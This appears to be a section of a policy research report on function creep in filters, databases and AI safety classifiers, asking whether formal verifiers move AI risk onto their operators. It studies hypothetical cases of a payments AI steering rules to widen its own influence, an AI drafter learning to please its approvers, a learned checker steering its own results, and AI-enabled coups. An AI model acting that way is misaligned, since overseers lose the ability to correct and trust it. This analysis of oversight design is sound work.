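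The ruling did not narrow what a court may order, but it changed the incentive to ask, because a cheap addition appeals mainly to someone who doesn't pay for it. If each new block costs £20,000 and the requester has to pay, requests worth less than that should disappear. A fee discourages a film studio less than a small business, and it doesn't deter a government that can spend public money.

### Eurodac, from asylum claims to police work

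Eurodac is the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. The EU created it in 2000 to support the Dublin rules on which country must handle an asylum claim, and it began operating in 2003. If a person applies in Germany after applying in Italy, the fingerprints match and Germany can ask Italy to take the person back.

In November 2005, the European Commission proposed letting security authorities search Eurodac in well-defined cases. It said the threshold for such searches must always be significantly higher than for criminal databases, because Eurodac holds the fingerprints of people with no criminal record. The EU granted police access in a 2013 regulation, and the first police searches took place in 2015. The latest regulation, adopted in May 2024, has applied since June 2026. *Resistance is futile* (Peers, 2024) compares the three sets of rules.

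| | Rules of 2000 | Rules of 2013 | Rules of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints, facial images, copies of identity documents |
| Police searches | None | Under strict conditions | Under looser conditions, and by name as well as by fingerprint |
| Records of people who crossed a border irregularly | Kept 2 years | Kept 18 months | Kept 5 years |
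| People found staying illegally | Optional check, nothing stored | Optional check, nothing stored | Compulsory, kept 5 years |

All six dimensions of scope grew except perhaps strictness, which has no obvious equivalent in a system that only looks for a match. The 2024 rules cover more people, and the purposes now include controlling irregular migration, protecting children, supporting the EU's visa and travel permit systems, and producing statistics. The consequences of a match have also grown, since governments may now pass data to countries outside the EU to return people there. Duration is harder to classify because the regulation has no end date, but records of people who crossed a border irregularly are now kept more than three times as long.

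Peers considers the justification inadequate. The Commission made no impact assessment specifically for these amendments, and he finds the reasons in the preamble sweeping. He also notes that the negotiators discussed deleting people's data once they became long-term residents, but dropped the idea.

Much of this growth doesn't meet Koops's definition of function creep, because it happened in public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) describes police access as a "further development" of Eurodac's original purpose and refers to "the expansion of the scope". EU legislators voted for it after eight years of negotiation. Those who call it creep are objecting that each step made the next look small, which may be true even when legislators vote publicly on every step.

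The timing fits the ratchet that Higgs described in the growth of government, because a crisis put the idea on the agenda and the idea outlasted the crisis. In 2015 countries sent 1.9 million sets of fingerprints to Eurodac, a record. That October the EU's governments backed a plan to explore using the database to return migrants, and the Commission proposed the new rules in 2016. By 2020 the number had fallen to about 645,000, the lowest in the period, yet the Commission revised and relaunched its proposal that year.

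The 2013 regulation that gave police access to Eurodac also reduced some of its scope by cutting the storage of irregular crossers' records from two years to 18 months, a limit that held until 2026. Police lose access to a refugee's record three years after a country grants protection, so *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the system, lists about 1.6 million of the 7.1 million stored records as blocked to the police. The 2024 rules also leave out people who fled the war in Ukraine under the EU's existing protection scheme.

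The police use the access far less than the legal change might suggest.

| Year | Searches by national police | Searches by Europol | All data sets sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 | 1,915,838 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 1,012,465 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 916,536 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 855,478 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 1,776,914 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,142,263 |

From 2015 to 2025 the police and Europol searched Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, about 9,300 times, which was less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic. In 2025 only nine countries made any such searches, and Germany and Austria accounted for almost nine in ten of the national ones. The police did not turn the database into a routine investigative tool in those first ten years, although critics had predicted they would.

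The reason the numbers stayed low is less clear. The strict conditions may have held the police back, or Eurodac may rarely help them. The 2024 rules provide a test because they loosen the conditions. For example, a match in another database no longer prevents the police from searching Eurodac. If searches rise sharply in the next few years, the old conditions were limiting them. Searches also rose from 466 in 2021 to 2,109 in 2023 without any new law, so part of the variation must come from how often investigators want to search.

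The new Eurodac system malfunctioned during an update on its first day, 12 June 2026, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day*, and Dutch officials said it had not been fully operational even before that. The malfunction delayed the wider use but did not change anyone's legal powers. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reports that the agency is already working on a further link, a tool that will compare identities across several EU databases to detect fraud.

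### Russia's blocklist

Russia's register of banned websites, like Cleanfeed, began as a way to protect children. A 2012 law let officials list pages with child abuse images, instructions for suicide or information about drugs, and required internet providers to block them. The register opened in November 2012. The parliament added pirated films in 2013, and from February 2014 it allowed the Prosecutor General to block calls for unauthorised protests without going to court. In March 2014, sixteen months after the register opened, providers blocked several opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

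The size of the list is harder to establish, because the government doesn't publish it in full. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere, working from leaked copies, found more than 100,000 domains on it in 2019. Blocking by address also affects sites that nobody meant to ban. When the authorities tried to block the messaging service Telegram in April 2018, they cut off well over ten million internet addresses, many of which belonged to unrelated customers of Amazon and Google. They lifted the Telegram ban in June 2020, so entries sometimes come off the list. They added Facebook and Instagram in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

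Britain and Russia both began with a list of pages harmful to children. After ten years, the British list had added piracy and counterfeits, while the Russian one had added the political opposition. The filter itself contributed little to this difference, which came from who could add entries and who could overrule them. British rights holders had to persuade a judge in a hearing where the internet provider could object.

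### Systems that held, shrank or never started

Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways since 2005. The system records where and when each lorry travels, which is useful to detectives, but the toll law forbids using the data for anything except the toll and bars the police from seizing it. Interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble wanted to open the data soon after the toll began. In 2013 the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office asked again, after a long hunt for a lorry driver who had fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles. His investigators had found the man by setting up their own number-plate readers. Parliament left the ban in place both times.

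The toll still expanded in other ways. At first it applied to lorries of 12 tonnes or more on motorways. The government lowered the limit to 7.5 tonnes in 2015, extended the toll to all federal trunk roads in 2018, and included most vehicles above 3.5 tonnes in 2024. The system now records many more drivers on many more roads, while the consequences of being recorded are the same as in 2005. The ban on other uses seems to have worked, but it did not limit whom the system covers and was never meant to.

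Britain's National Identity Register is the clearest example of a system that shrank, because the government destroyed it. A 2006 law created the register alongside a new identity card. Both parties in the coalition that took office in May 2010 had promised to abolish the scheme, and they passed the repeal that December. In February 2011 officials wiped and shredded around 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes containing the details of about 15,000 cardholders. The register was easy to abolish because few people or agencies depended on it. Eurodac would be much harder to abolish because 31 countries rely on it for their daily asylum work. The repeal did not end the requirement for foreign nationals to carry biometric permits.

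In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would have compared photos on customers' iPhones with a list of known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its online storage. Apple's staff could have viewed the matching images and reported the account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it paused the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

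Apple's reasons for cancelling its system are close to the ones BT gave in 2004 for keeping the option to cancel. BT meant to cancel once the pressure came, but by then a court could stop it from doing so. Apple cancelled before its system had any users, when there was nothing for a court to order it to extend. McIntyre expected the Newzbin2 ruling to discourage other voluntary filters against child abuse, and he doubted that Irish providers would want to build one. If he was right, the fear of expansion also does harm, because some useful filters will never be built.

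### Classifiers in front of AI models

The existing systems most similar to an AI gatekeeper are the classifiers that AI developers place around their own models. A classifier is a smaller model that reads a user's request, the main model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it finds forbidden content. Anthropic, for example, trains some of its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. Another model uses the list to generate thousands of training examples. To cover a new subject, the company can add a section to the list and retrain the classifier.

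| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Monitor for biological and chemical dangers, with the models o3 and o4-mini |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with a US government agency |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Half as many false alarms as in May, according to the company |
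| February 2026 | Anthropic | Six new detectors for misuse in hacking, with Claude Opus 4.6 |

The subjects covered therefore widened from weapons of mass destruction to hacking in about nine months, much faster than those of Cleanfeed or Eurodac. The developers made all of these decisions themselves and did not need approval from a legislature or court, although government experts helped with the nuclear classifier. Both companies acted before they were sure of the danger. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and switched them on as a precaution. OpenAI gave a similar reason two months later when it tightened its biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web.

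This growth is easier to justify than most, because the models became more capable and the old categories stopped covering what they could help people do. A payments gate whose proposer learns to write computer programs would need new rules for the same reason. Whether such growth keeps up with a danger or goes beyond the original purpose depends on how the operator described that purpose. The hacking detectors go beyond "prevent mass-casualty weapons" but fall within "prevent catastrophic misuse".

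Neither company seems to have withdrawn a subject from its classifiers during this period, but both loosened related policies. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it formally tests new models for, and said it would handle the subject through its other rules. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on political campaign content in its usage policy with a narrower one on deception and on targeting voters. Anthropic also reduced its classifiers' false alarms, making them less strict in the way that matters most to users. It let some customers in biology and security apply for exemptions, and when a classifier stopped a conversation, the user could continue it with an older, less capable model.

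Developers have a reason for this restraint that the operator of a payments gate may lack, because their customers can leave. A chemistry teacher who gets a refusal knows it at once and can try a competitor's model, so the developer bears more of the harm from a wrongful refusal. A caterer who wants the city's business can't go elsewhere for it.

### The cases together

| System | First purpose | Extension or limit | Who decided | Time from start |
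|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed and UK web blocking | Child abuse images | Copyright, then trade marks | High Court, at rights holders' request | 7 years, then 10 |
| Eurodac | Allocating asylum claims | Police access, then migration control and children from age six | EU legislators, on the Commission's proposals | 10 years from operation to the 2013 law, 21 to the 2024 law |
| Russian blocklist | Protecting children | Piracy, protest, news | Parliament and prosecutors | 16 months to political sites |
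| German lorry toll | Charging for road use | More vehicles and roads, no police use | Parliament | Ban has held since 2005 |
| UK identity register | Identity checks | Destroyed | Newly elected government | 5 years from the law |
| Apple's photo scanning | Child abuse images | Abandoned before launch | Apple | 16 months from the announcement |
| Classifiers on AI models, from May 2025 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Hacking added, fewer false alarms | The developers | About 9 months |

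None of these systems expanded its own authority. Cleanfeed would have gone on blocking the same list indefinitely if the studios had not gone to court. Each expansion came from an institution and can be traced to a judge, a regulation or a company announcement. Where systems kept their original scope or ended, that also resulted from particular decisions, such as the one to leave the German ban in place after a frightening crime.

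### Which cases people write down

These seven systems can't show how often checkers expand, because writers mostly cover a filter when its scope changes or when somebody tries and fails to change it. People rarely write about a parking permit database that has only checked permits for fifteen years. Kornweitz treats function creep as normal but does not count the systems whose scope stayed the same, and no published study seems to count both the systems that expanded and those that didn't.

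Published accounts could overstate how often checkers expand. Suppose 20 of 100 checkers expand, and articles cover half of those but only one in fifty of the rest. Readers will find ten articles about expansion and one or two about restraint, and will conclude that about 86% of checkers expand. They would see the same 86% if 60 of the 100 expanded and articles covered half of those and one in eight of the rest, so we can't tell from the literature alone which figure is right.

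Cleanfeed also shows that a count of systems that kept their original scope would depend on when it was made. Cleanfeed blocked only child abuse sites for seven years, and a survey of filters in 2010 would have listed it as a success. The German ban is better evidence because it is now more than twenty years old, but a single vote could end it. A system that has expanded will always count as having done so, while one that has kept its scope could still expand later unless its operator destroys the data, as Britain did.

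A useful study would start from a complete list, such as every database a country's parliament created in a given year, and follow each one for a fixed period. It would record requests to extend a system as well as actual changes, because we learn little about how well limits work from a system that nobody asked to extend. The German toll's limits, by contrast, have held through at least two serious requests. The study would also have to measure legal authority separately from use, since Eurodac's legal scope grew enormously while police searches stayed rare.

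### How closely these systems resemble a formal verifier

Cleanfeed is quite close to a verifier that only compares account numbers with a list. Its specification is the list, it has no world model, and it gives the same answer to the same request every time. BT only had to add addresses to extend it, and the judge relied on that ease. A proof checker needs a formal rule for each new subject, and a court might have found it excessive to make BT write one for piracy.

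Eurodac is less like an AI gatekeeper in one respect, since it blocks nothing. It checks whether two sets of fingerprints match, and officials decide what to do. For a partial print from a crime scene, it returns a list of likely candidates. Yet Eurodac may be the better guide to what could happen to a formal verifier, because little of its growth depended on the technology. Matching a child's fingerprints for the police is much the same task as matching an adult's for an asylum office. The EU changed whose prints went in, who could ask for a search, how long the records lasted and what followed from a match. A government could make similar changes to the use of a proof checker without changing the proof system.

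Unlike the older systems, Apple's design and the AI classifiers use a threshold that depends on estimates. Apple chose 30 matches to make false accusations extremely unlikely, and its engineers could have changed that number without changing the list. The classifiers are closer than Apple's design to the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, because people list the forbidden subjects in ordinary language. They learn differently from that predictor, because their developers train them on examples that a model generated from the list and adjust them when they block too much or too little.

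Cleanfeed and the classifiers support the expectation that a list or a plain-language rule can be extended quickly. But only the classifiers check an AI's output in real time, and the changes listed for them span less than a year.

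## Whether the risk is removed, reduced or moved

People expanded all the filters and databases that grew. This fits the claim that verifiers move the risk to the people who run them, but it can't show that the risk moved. To establish that, we would need to know what the same people would have done with a guardian agent in place of the filter.

### The claim in premises

Nobody seems to have written the claim out step by step, so this version is a reconstruction:

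1. A gatekeeper's authority grows only when something selects for more of it.
2. A verifier doesn't select for more authority.
3. Operators do.
4. So when a verifier replaces a guardian agent, the risk moves to the operators.

The first premise is plausible only if selection can happen without a motive. Suppose ten contractors check payments for cities. Five have a clerk review every rejection, and five let the gate's verdict stand, which is cheaper. If the firms with clerks lose a fifth of their business to the others each year, the share of payments on which the gate has the last word rises from 50% to about 84% in five years, though no firm has changed its practice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which companies replace managers with AI to avoid an economic disadvantage, without anyone meaning to surrender authority. Chance can also expand a gate's authority,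 for instance when a bad month of fraud makes a retrained world model stricter, but it should reduce that authority about as often.

The second premise holds for a proof checker but is less certain for a learned one, since nobody has tested consequence-invariant training at scale. In any case, the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not cover misuse by the people who deploy the predictor, whom the third premise concerns.

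That premise is true of some operators. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which doubts the wisdom of new enforcement powers over AI, officials who face little outside accountability may enforce the law to serve their own ends. An ambitious regulator may pursue popular targets for publicity and neglect harms that get less attention. In the city, such an official might extend the gate to one famous building firm and ignore a hundred small frauds. But Germany's parliament twice left the lorry toll data closed to the police, so the evidence supports little more than saying that the premise often holds.

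Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a roof leaks in two places and a builder repairs one, all the remaining water comes through the other leak, but no more than before. The risk has moved only if operators widen a verifier's authority more than they would have widened a guardian agent's, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

Few writers directly take a position on whether the risk is removed, reduced or moved. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the predictor's own misalignment, which implies that the risk is reduced but not removed. Santoro comes closest to saying that it moves. He argues that discretion shifts into the design of city systems while human review continues at the end, but the systems he discusses set their own intermediate objectives, and he doesn't compare them with verifiers.

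### A guardian agent has operators too

The city's guardian agent would also have a council to set its goal, an office to pay for its servers and a police force that wanted its files. The pressures that widen a verifier's authority would act on the guardian too, perhaps faster, since the council could extend its goal with one sentence. On this view, a verifier reduces the risk because it removes one source of growth and leaves these pressures unchanged.

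Some invented figures show how much would have to go wrong to cancel the gain. Suppose a guardian agent has a 2% chance each year of seriously extending its own authority, and a 1% chance that its operators will do so. A verifier cuts the first figure to 0.1%. The total falls from 3% to 1.1%, and the gain disappears only if the institutional risk rises to 2.9%. (Adding the two chances counts years in which both happen twice. If they are independent, the exact figure is 2.88%.)

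| Institutional risk with a guardian | Institutional risk that cancels the gain | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 6.9% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.2 times |

The intrinsic risk falls by 1.9 points in every row. People who think institutions are the main danger therefore have the most reason to worry that the risk will move to the operators, because a small proportional increase in institutional risk cancels the benefit. Someone who puts the guardian's intrinsic risk at 20% has much less reason to worry, because with a starting institutional risk of 1%, operators would have to become about twenty-one times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

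Institutional risk is most likely to rise because people trust a verifier more than a guardian agent. A council that would let a guardian agent oversee one department might let a proof checker oversee three. If the verifier carries a 1% institutional risk and a 0.1% intrinsic risk per department, its total risk is 2.2% with two departments and 3.3% with three, compared with 3% for a guardian overseeing one. The wider coverage may still be worthwhile, because these totals leave out the harm the gate prevents.

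ARIA is counting on this trust in its 2026 thesis, which looks forward to AI that can operate in areas that now require human oversight at every step. The thesis also notes that as proof checking scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the wider the coverage, the more depends on whoever writes them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more generally that people may hand decisions to systems that seem more reliable, each time for good reasons, until the institutions they could use to challenge those decisions have weakened. It adds that dependence and temporary delegation don't by themselves amount to a permanent loss of control.

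Car safety offers a rough comparison. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking enough extra risks to cancel out the lives it saved. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. If councils resemble drivers, extra trust would cancel only part of the verifier's benefit. But councils may lose more of the benefit than drivers do, because a driver who speeds can still be hurt, while a council that extends a gate puts most of the cost on its suppliers.

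The figures also rest on the assumption that every expansion is equally harmful. If a council's expansion does half as much harm as a guardian's, because voters or courts can undo it, the institutional risk would have to rise to 4.8% before the city was worse off. The case that the risk is reduced therefore depends heavily on how easily people can reverse what an institution has done.

### Whether people can see the growth and challenge it

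When a council expands a gatekeeper's authority, it usually leaves a record, such as a by-law, a contract or the minutes of a vote, and the process takes time. The latest expansion of Eurodac took eight years of negotiation. A guardian agent could freeze a hundred accounts overnight and explain its reasons only afterwards, if someone asked.

Software can also make officials easier to watch. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that officials' discretion and accountability can grow together, because systems such as Boston's 311 service for residents' requests record approvals, overrides and the timing of decisions. The paper offers this as a framework and calls for empirical cases to test it. A verifier should support this kind of accountability, since it can log every rejection with the rule and estimate behind it.

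Some philosophers go further and see automation as a limit on power. According to *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that replacing the discretion of front-line officials makes people less dependent on anyone's arbitrary will, and that we should support automation for the same reasons we support the rule of law. For example, a clerk who dislikes a caterer can lose her invoice, while the city's verifier treats her like everyone else. However, the argument concerns officials who apply rules. The people who write the rules keep their discretion, and once the clerks have gone, this smaller group holds all of it.

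Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that seeing a decision may not be enough to challenge it. The scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only in the other six. Averaging would assign her A$500 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, so the program would calculate that she had been overpaid. She could see her debt, but she would have needed to know about the averaging to explain why it was wrong.

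A Royal Commission found Robodebt's method unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Kereopa-Yorke and others that blames the failure on the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation. There was no register of sources, no channel for escalating a problem, and no published criteria for testing a decision. Van Toorn and Carney call such places "algorithmic grey holes", which legal remedies effectively don't reach. Robodebt had no goals and used simple arithmetic, so it is a fair warning about verifiers. Institutions eventually stopped and condemned it, which supports the view that people can challenge this kind of growth in authority, but only after it had harmed many of them.

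### The officials who could refuse

Challenges from outside an institution often depend on people inside it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, officials use judgement when they apply the law, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI takes over these roles, states need their citizens less, and people could permanently lose influence even if no AI seeks power. They also note that governments will find the change attractive because an AI system under firm control doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

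Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the related argument, in a 2025 report presented in the post *AI-enabled coups*, that a small group seeking to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to the group could replace people who would have refused. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends the worry to ordinary government, warning that enforcement by AI may give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the systems. It also suggests that perfect enforcement could obstruct legal reform. One reason might be that people often recognize a bad law when officials decline to apply it or others get away with breaking it.

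*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes the strongest claim for the clerks. It argues that a bureaucracy has two purposes, carrying out legislation legitimately and keeping conditions stable over the long term, and that both require officials who are moral agents.

None of these works compares verifiers with guardian agents, but together they give a reason to accept the missing premise. Suppose the mayor wants to stop a grant to a charity that has criticised her. If the payments office has twenty clerks, each with a 5% chance of refusing and going to the press, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If three engineers maintain an automated gate instead, each with the same 5% chance, it is about 14%. A verifier will never object, because it enforces a rule against the charity just as it enforces a rule against sanctioned accounts.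 A guardian agent might object, since cutting off the charity does nothing to keep money from sanctioned people, so in this one respect a system without goals is more useful to a dishonest operator.

Logs can make up for the missing clerks if someone outside the mayor's office reads them. If an outside auditor has a 60% chance of noticing the new rule and publishing it, the chance of the story getting out returns to about 66%. If only the mayor's office receives the log, the chance stays at 14%. Frightened colleagues tend to keep quiet together, so the clerks' chances of speaking out are probably not independent, and the old arrangement was weaker than it looks.

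Designers could also try to build refusal into the machine. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to make AI agents decline unlawful instructions, so that they don't become "AI henchmen" who serve their principals whatever the law says. It objects that nobody can reduce the behaviour of systems trained by deep learning to fixed rules. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that we expect human subordinates to question illegal or unethical orders and that designers can make AI systems refuse some commands too, but that people disagree about which ones they should refuse. A gatekeeper that may refuse its operator also has a wider scope, because it judges the council's instructions as well as the payments. If it needs broad judgement to do this, the city has brought back some of what it disliked about the guardian agent.

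### Resistance from outside

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that reinforces the risk, gives little attention to organised resistance, and assumes that AI spreads at much the same pace everywhere. He expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ, and he expects conflict. English textile workers, for example, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used collective bargaining to demand limits on AI.

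He is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely, although he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A payments gate may be harder to resist than a loom, because a supplier who is refused can't easily tell whether the council has changed a rule, tightened the threshold or adopted a new world model, and suppliers who lost money may never find each other.

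*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Residents may not care how the gate works as long as caterers get paid and sanctioned men don't. They can vote out a council that fails at either, but voting helps only while they can connect the failure to the gate.

Losing the insiders could also raise the intrinsic risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use humans to control it. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in the city. If the council dismisses the clerks so that it can apply its rules without argument, it also loses the people most likely to notice that a learned checker has started steering its own results.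 The break-even sum counts the two risks separately, so it makes the verifier look safer than it is if a rise in one raises the other.

### When an AI drafts and a committee signs

In the cases so far, it has been clear who expanded the gate's authority. Suppose instead that the city has an AI draft changes to the gate's rules, and a committee decides which to adopt. In one year the AI drafts 200 changes, of which 120 would widen the gate's authority and 80 would narrow it. The committee approves 98% of each group, so it adopts about 39 more widening changes than narrowing ones. The gate gets its legal authority from the committee, but the committee has no influence on whether that authority grows or shrinks, because it approves both kinds of change at the same rate. The authority grows because the AI drafted more changes that widen it.

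The drafter could expand authority even if nobody built it to seek authority. If developers trained it on the city's past decisions, which contain more new rules than repeals, it may continue that pattern. If they rewarded it for drafts that passed, it may also have learned what the committee likes to read.

Santoro calls this error the "oversight fallacy". Officials attach accountability to the visible outcome, but the choices that matter are made earlier, in setting objectives and trade-offs that the officials never see. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as a badly calibrated estimate, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh one group's interests against another's. A committee that approves nearly everything may catch some administrative errors and still regularly make political ones.

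A high approval rate doesn't prove that the committee is idle, since the drafts may be good. An auditor could test the committee by secretly adding twenty drafts that plainly overreach. If the committee signs nineteen of them, its signature carries no information, and it makes sense to treat the drafter as the source of any growth in authority, even though a person signs every rule. If it rejects nineteen, the committee is still the operator in practice.

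### When the vendor earns money on each refusal

Suppose the council pays the gate's supplier £5 for each blocked payment. With 100,000 payments a year and a 1% rejection rate, the supplier earns £5,000. It also maintains the world model, which includes an estimate of how often firms hide their owners, and there are usually several defensible ways to make that estimate. By choosing the most cautious one, the supplier could raise the rejection rate to 3% and its income to £15,000 without changing the rule or the threshold.

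In *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, which *Law Proofing the Future* cites, the legal scholars Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue that public agencies can also pursue money for self-interested reasons. Paying the supplier for refusals gives it the simplest form of this motive. The council may not notice, because the supplier can honestly say that the verifier is neutral between outcomes.

Freezing both the council and the supplier's updates would stop the growth in authority. Freezing the council alone would not, which could make the growth seem intrinsic to the gate. The supplier was therefore acting as an operator, whatever the contract called it, so the city's test of the gate has to include everyone who can change any of its parts.

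This is a bad arrangement but a poor example of risk being moved. A supplier paid per refusal would tune a guardian agent just as greedily, and the guardian would be better at finding things to refuse. The city would still gain by choosing the verifier. It would lose only if the council accepted the contract because a verifier seemed too mechanical to abuse.

### When the proposer asks for new rules

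In the last case, the pressure comes from the payments AI, which the gate is there to restrain. Suppose its developers have trained it to get payments through on time. It notices that the gate rarely stops a payment that comes with a machine-readable certificate of ownership, which the AI can produce and the city's remaining clerks can't. It writes to the council recommending that every payment carry one. The advice sounds prudent, and the council agrees.

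The gate now rejects 1% of the AI's payments and, say, 30% of the clerks', so departments give the rest of their payments to the AI. The gate applies a new rule to more people, and the AI has more work and influence than before, although it has never tried to deceive or get around the verifier.

Kulveit and colleagues describe companies doing this with governments. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, which then brings them more wealth. The paper's historical example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape law and public attitudes. The payments AI has no money, but it has the council's attention and knows in detail which rules would help it.

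The relocation claim doesn't cover this case, because the goal-seeking is in the proposer rather than in the gatekeeper or the people who run it. Replacing a guardian agent with a verifier leaves the proposer's incentives unchanged. It may even give the proposer more influence, because a guardian that protected public money would have its own reasons to question the proposer's advice, while a verifier checks a proposed rule change only if somebody submits it. To test whether the proposer is the source of the pressure for new rules, an auditor could block its messages to the council for several months and count how many requests for new rules remain.

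### Whether operator and checker act as one agent

These cases suggest testing the city and its gate together, because an arrangement can pursue a goal that none of its parts has alone. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that organisations can be agents in their own right, though they weren't writing about gatekeepers. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) defines automatic authorities as automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, largely by determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The city's gate fits this definition even though it has no goals.

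Lazar's epigraph is a 1926 passage by the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that a tool can come to rule its users as though it had intentions, when the real cause is that the users have none. This is a fairly good description of the committee that signs everything, but a poor one of the mayor, who knows what she wants and has found a tool that carries it out without resistance.

One way to tell whether the pair has a goal is to put obstacles in its path. Suppose a court forbids the city to block payments to people who owe it tax. The gate office then lowers the threshold for firms that file their accounts late, most of which owe tax. When the court stops that too, the office demands a form that only firms without tax debts can complete. An observer who assumed that the office and its gate were after tax debtors could predict the next attempt. When Newzbin moved out of the court's reach,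 the film studios similarly turned to BT's filter. If the gate's authority stops growing at the first obstacle, or grows in an unrelated direction, incentives and habit explain the growth better than a shared goal.

An institution with a goal would still differ from a guardian agent. Its members disagree, resign and lose elections, and a new council may drop the old aim. It is also short-sighted. In the ten-channel example, when a channel's drawbacks about equalled its benefits, the guardian that looked one step ahead stopped at four channels, while the one that planned the whole expansion went on to ten. A council that votes on one extension a year usually resembles the first guardian.

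A good predictor could change that. If the council asks what extending the gate to all six remaining channels would do, an honest answer will include their combined effect. The council can then make the same calculation as the far-sighted guardian and reach the same decision, using advice from a system that has no preference about how many channels the city watches.

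## Rules that can hold a gatekeeper's scope in place

A council that distrusts its successors could lock the gate's rules for good, but then nobody could correct them. Suppose a locked rule covers only accounts on the sanctions list, and six months later an auditor finds that £300,000 has reached a sanctioned man through his cousin's company. The gate will go on letting those payments through. If the council instead keeps the power to correct the rule, anyone holding that power can also widen the rule. The council could add companies that sanctioned people own through relatives, then use the same power a month later to add firms that are late with their taxes.

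Allowing only changes that reduce what the gate can block would solve part of the problem. The council could stop the gate from rejecting a caterer who shares a surname with a sanctioned man, but it couldn't make the gate block payments to the cousin's company, because any repair that stops a harmful payment expands the gate's scope. Guardian agents face the same dilemma. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be inhibited from changing its own goals, which would also preserve whatever its builders got wrong.

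The council can also make changes difficult but not impossible by requiring several parties to approve each one. Suppose each party, deciding independently, approves 90% of changes that correct a real mistake and 30% of those that overreach.

| Who must approve | Overreaching changes adopted | Needed corrections adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 30% | 90% |
| Two of three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 2.7% | 73% |
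| Four of five | 3.1% | 92% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

If all five parties must agree, almost no overreach gets through, but two in five corrections fail. Requiring four of five to agree stops nearly as much overreach as requiring all of three, and blocks far fewer corrections. But this advantage depends on the parties judging independently. If all five rely on the gate office's briefing, they will tend to approve or refuse together, and the results will move back towards those for one party.

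### Limits on what the data may be used for

Data protection law restrains a gate by limiting how it can use personal data. Under the purpose limitation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it must consider the link between the original and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. The principle mainly limits the rules a gate applies and the consequences of a verdict. If the city collected a caterer's bank details to check them against the sanctions list, it would struggle to justify using them to find out whether she owes tax.

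The exceptions are wide. People can consent to a new use, and research, archiving and statistics count as compatible. A national or EU law can also permit an incompatible use if it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including national security, crime prevention and taxation. Britain kept the principle after it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes that count as compatible, including tax collection. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so it would do little for a building firm. The city writes the first statement of purpose, and "protecting public funds" would cover sanctions, tax debts and late accounts from the first day, although a regulator might reject it as too vague.

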